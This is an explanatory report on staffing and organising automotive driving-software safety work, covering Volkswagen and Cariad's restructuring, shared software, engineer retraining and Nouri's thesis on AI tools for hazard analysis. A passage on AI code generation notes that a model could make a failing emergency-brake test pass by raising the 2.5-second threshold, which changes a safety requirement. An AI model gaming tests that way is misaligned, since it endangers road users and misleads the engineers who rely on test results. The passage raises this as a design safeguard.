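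In Europe, Volkswagen reorganised the work again in October 2026, combining the development of driver assistance and highly automated driving in a new organisation, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Autoindustrie in Wolfsburg*. Jakobi reports in *Audi übernimmt Leitung für autonomes Fahren im VW-Konzern* that Audi has taken the lead under the name OneTeam and Volkswagen is working more closely with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British driving software company Wayve.

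Heise online's *Cariad* describes Cariad as mainly a coordinator that integrates code from partners. Volkswagen denies this and says it is turning Cariad into a "slim unit".

### What partners can and can't take over

A partner can supply programmers, finished software and much of the safety evidence. The carmaker still has to judge that evidence, connect the software to the rest of the car and show that the whole car is safe. Under the UN rules, it also has to assess whether each update affects an approval. A carmaker that buys its driving software therefore needs fewer programmers, but just as many people who can find gaps in the partner's hazard analysis.

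More partners also mean more interfaces. Industriemagazin's *Kapitulation oder Geniestreich?* describes Volkswagen's new approach as a mosaic, with the chassis from Wolfsburg, the electronic architecture from California, driver assistance from Stuttgart, sensors from Israel and image recognition from Beijing. Five parties have up to

5 × 4 / 2 = 10

pairs of interfaces, each of which may need a safety contract. In practice, many of the pairs won't exchange data directly, but an engineer has to find out which ones do. The ID.EVERY1, a small electric car due in 2027, will be the first big European test of whether this arrangement gives Volkswagen more control or makes it more dependent.

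Changing partners also takes a lot of staff time. Cheaper technology from China could put pressure on Volkswagen's alliance with Rivian, according to Industriemagazin's *VW hat Milliarden in Rivian investiert*. If Volkswagen switched, it might save money on development, but its safety engineers would have to analyse new interfaces while still supporting the cars built on the old ones.

### Sharing software with competitors

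Rival companies can also write software together. In September 2026, Autohaus' *Software Defined Vehicle* reported that carmakers and suppliers would develop parts of their software jointly. The best candidates are parts that customers never notice, such as the software that passes messages between programs or restarts a program after a crash.

Joint development can save safety engineers as well as programmers. Suppose eight companies each employ three engineers to maintain the safety evidence for nearly identical software, 24 in total. If they share the software, six engineers might maintain the common evidence, and each company might need one more to check that it applies to its own cars:

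6 + 8 × 1 = 14 engineers.

The other ten could work on the driving functions. Assessors would save time too, because one assessment of the common part could serve all eight companies.

ISO 26262 has a procedure for components developed without knowing which car they will go into, which it calls "safety elements out of context". The developers write down what they assume about the car, for example that a separate timer will detect within 100 milliseconds if the software stops. Each carmaker then has to check that these assumptions hold for its own car. If it skips the check, the safety evidence may not apply to that car, even if the evidence is excellent.

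A dangerous fault in shared software can affect every company's cars at once, and eight companies may take a long time to agree on a fix. They would need a rule that lets a small group release an urgent fix, and each company would still have to test it in its own cars.

### Retraining the people they already have

A company with too few safety engineers could retrain some of its surplus software engineers. The roughly 500 Cariad employees from the Bosch project are obvious candidates, because they already know driver assistance. If one in ten became a safety engineer, Volkswagen could put one in each of 50 teams. These engineers couldn't independently assess the system they had built, but they could later assess another one.

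Retraining takes time from the experts who are already scarce. Suppose 20 developers each need half a day of an experienced safety engineer's time every week for a year:

20 × 0.5 = 10 days per week.

That is the full working time of two experts. A company with only five would lose 40 per cent of its safety capacity during the training year. It could train the developers in smaller groups, or let them learn by doing real safety work under supervision, so that some of the mentoring also produces evidence the project needs.

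Courses alone are unlikely to be enough, because experienced engineers may find it hard to change their habits, as the experiments on test-driven development suggested. A two-day course on agile safety may teach an engineer what a safety story is, but deciding whether a changed camera means a hazard must be rated again takes practice on real changes.

### AI tools: less work or more review?

AI tools could help with all three shortages if they reduced the time experts need for each change. A group at Chalmers University of Technology has worked on this with Volvo Cars. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a doctoral thesis, brings the group's studies together. Nouri, who also led the DevSafeOps review discussed earlier, built prototypes and evaluated them through interviews, case studies and experiments.

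One prototype uses several cooperating language model agents to automate the hazard analysis and risk assessment. For lane centring, one agent in such a system might list ways the steering could go wrong, a second might combine them with driving situations, and a third might propose ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Engineers would then correct a draft instead of starting with an empty table.

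In another group of experiments, a language model writes code for rule-based driving functions and revises it using feedback from a simulation. For example, the emergency brake described earlier waits until a collision is 2.5 seconds away. In simulation, the car hits a stationary vehicle at about 48 km/h. The tool reports the collision to the model, which then writes a new version of the code.

In this example, the easiest way for the model to make the test pass is to raise the 2.5 seconds, but that would change a safety requirement, and the car might then brake hard when it shouldn't. The tool should therefore be allowed to change the code but not the requirement or the tests. If no code can pass, an engineer has to decide what to change.

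Nouri also brought information from cars in service back into development using a model that interprets images and text. For learned software, Nouri used 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions so that engineers can edit it. They could, for example, add a pedestrian to a recorded street to produce training images of a situation too rare or dangerous to film. This mainly reduces the work of collecting data and does little to reduce assessors' workload.

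Nouri concludes that these tools can support safety work with less involvement from engineers, provided there are safeguards. Whether they relieve the scarcest experts depends on who has to check the output. In this invented example, an AI tool drafts the hazard analysis for a change:

| | By hand | With an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time | 40 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent reviewer's time | 8 hours | 14 hours |
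| Total | 48 hours | 38 hours |
| Analyses that one reviewer can check in 1,760 working hours | 220 | 125 |

The reviewer needs longer because the draft is longer and the analyst can't always explain why something is in it. The company saves ten hours on each analysis, but if reviewers' time is the limit, it completes 43 per cent fewer of them. It would be better for the analyst to spend 30 hours and hand over a short draft with a reason for every rating. If the reviewer then needs only 8 hours again, the total is still 38 hours and the reviewer can check 220 analyses a year.

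Reviewers may also trust a well-written draft too much. A missing hazard is harder to notice than a wrong rating. A company can test its reviewers by removing ten known hazards from a completed analysis and counting how many they miss. If they miss three, they need a different method, such as making their own list of hazards before reading the draft.

Generated tests cause a similar problem. A tool can write 200 unit tests in minutes, but an engineer needs almost seven hours to read them at two minutes each. Six well-chosen tests were enough for the simple brake function. The tool should write tests from the requirement alone so that they don't mirror the code.

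The AUMOVIO trial described earlier relied on the developers' impressions, which don't show how much time other people spent on reviews. A better trial would measure the hours everyone spends on a change before it is approved, and count the faults found afterwards.

Cariad is also investing in AI. In June 2026 it opened a software campus in Berlin, with around 1,000 people working on AI technologies (Leggett, 2026, *VW CARIAD unit opens automotive software campus*). Cariad says it is becoming an AI company, which Schwuchow finds vague. If the company uses AI tools to justify cutting reviewers, it will probably slow down review, which is already its slowest step.

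### Is the real obstacle organisation?

The argument that carmakers need better organisation and contracts more than extra staff is convincing when applied to programmers. Cariad had thousands of employees and the Bosch alliance had more than 1,000 experts, but neither produced what Volkswagen wanted in time. The team in China developed a finished car from scratch in 18 months.

The comparison with China isn't entirely fair, however. That team worked with Xpeng on a new architecture for one market, whereas Cariad had to serve many brands with existing cars. The 18-month figure also comes from a Volkswagen executive and doesn't measure how thorough the safety work was.

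Contracts can cause delays that hiring more engineers won't fix. Suppose a supplier needs one day to analyse the effect of a small change, but first spends ten working days negotiating with the carmaker over who pays. Doubling the number of engineers might save half a day, while a contract that includes a fixed number of analysis days each month would save almost all of the negotiating time.

Companies can also organise shared hazard analysis better. Nouri's thesis adapts systems-theoretic process analysis, the control-loop method, so that several companies can carry it out together. For lane centring, the camera supplier could analyse what happens if the lane position arrives late, while the steering supplier analyses a late or excessive steering command. The carmaker would still have to check the complete loop, because the delays add up.

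Organisation can't fully replace expertise. Staggering sprints and choosing carefully what to review can halve the work or shorten the queue, but they don't help if nobody outside the project understands the braking software. Reorganising can even make the lack of expertise worse. The 2025 cuts at Cariad fell mainly on administrative and coordination roles, and a safety manager's job is largely coordination. A company that wants fewer meetings could easily remove the people who notice when two teams rely on different assumptions.

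A carmaker could start with the measures that cost least, such as one product owner who can refuse requests, staggered reviews, and supplier contracts that allow time for changes. If finished work still waits weeks for review, the company needs more reviewers and should start training them early, since they can't become experts within a few sprints.
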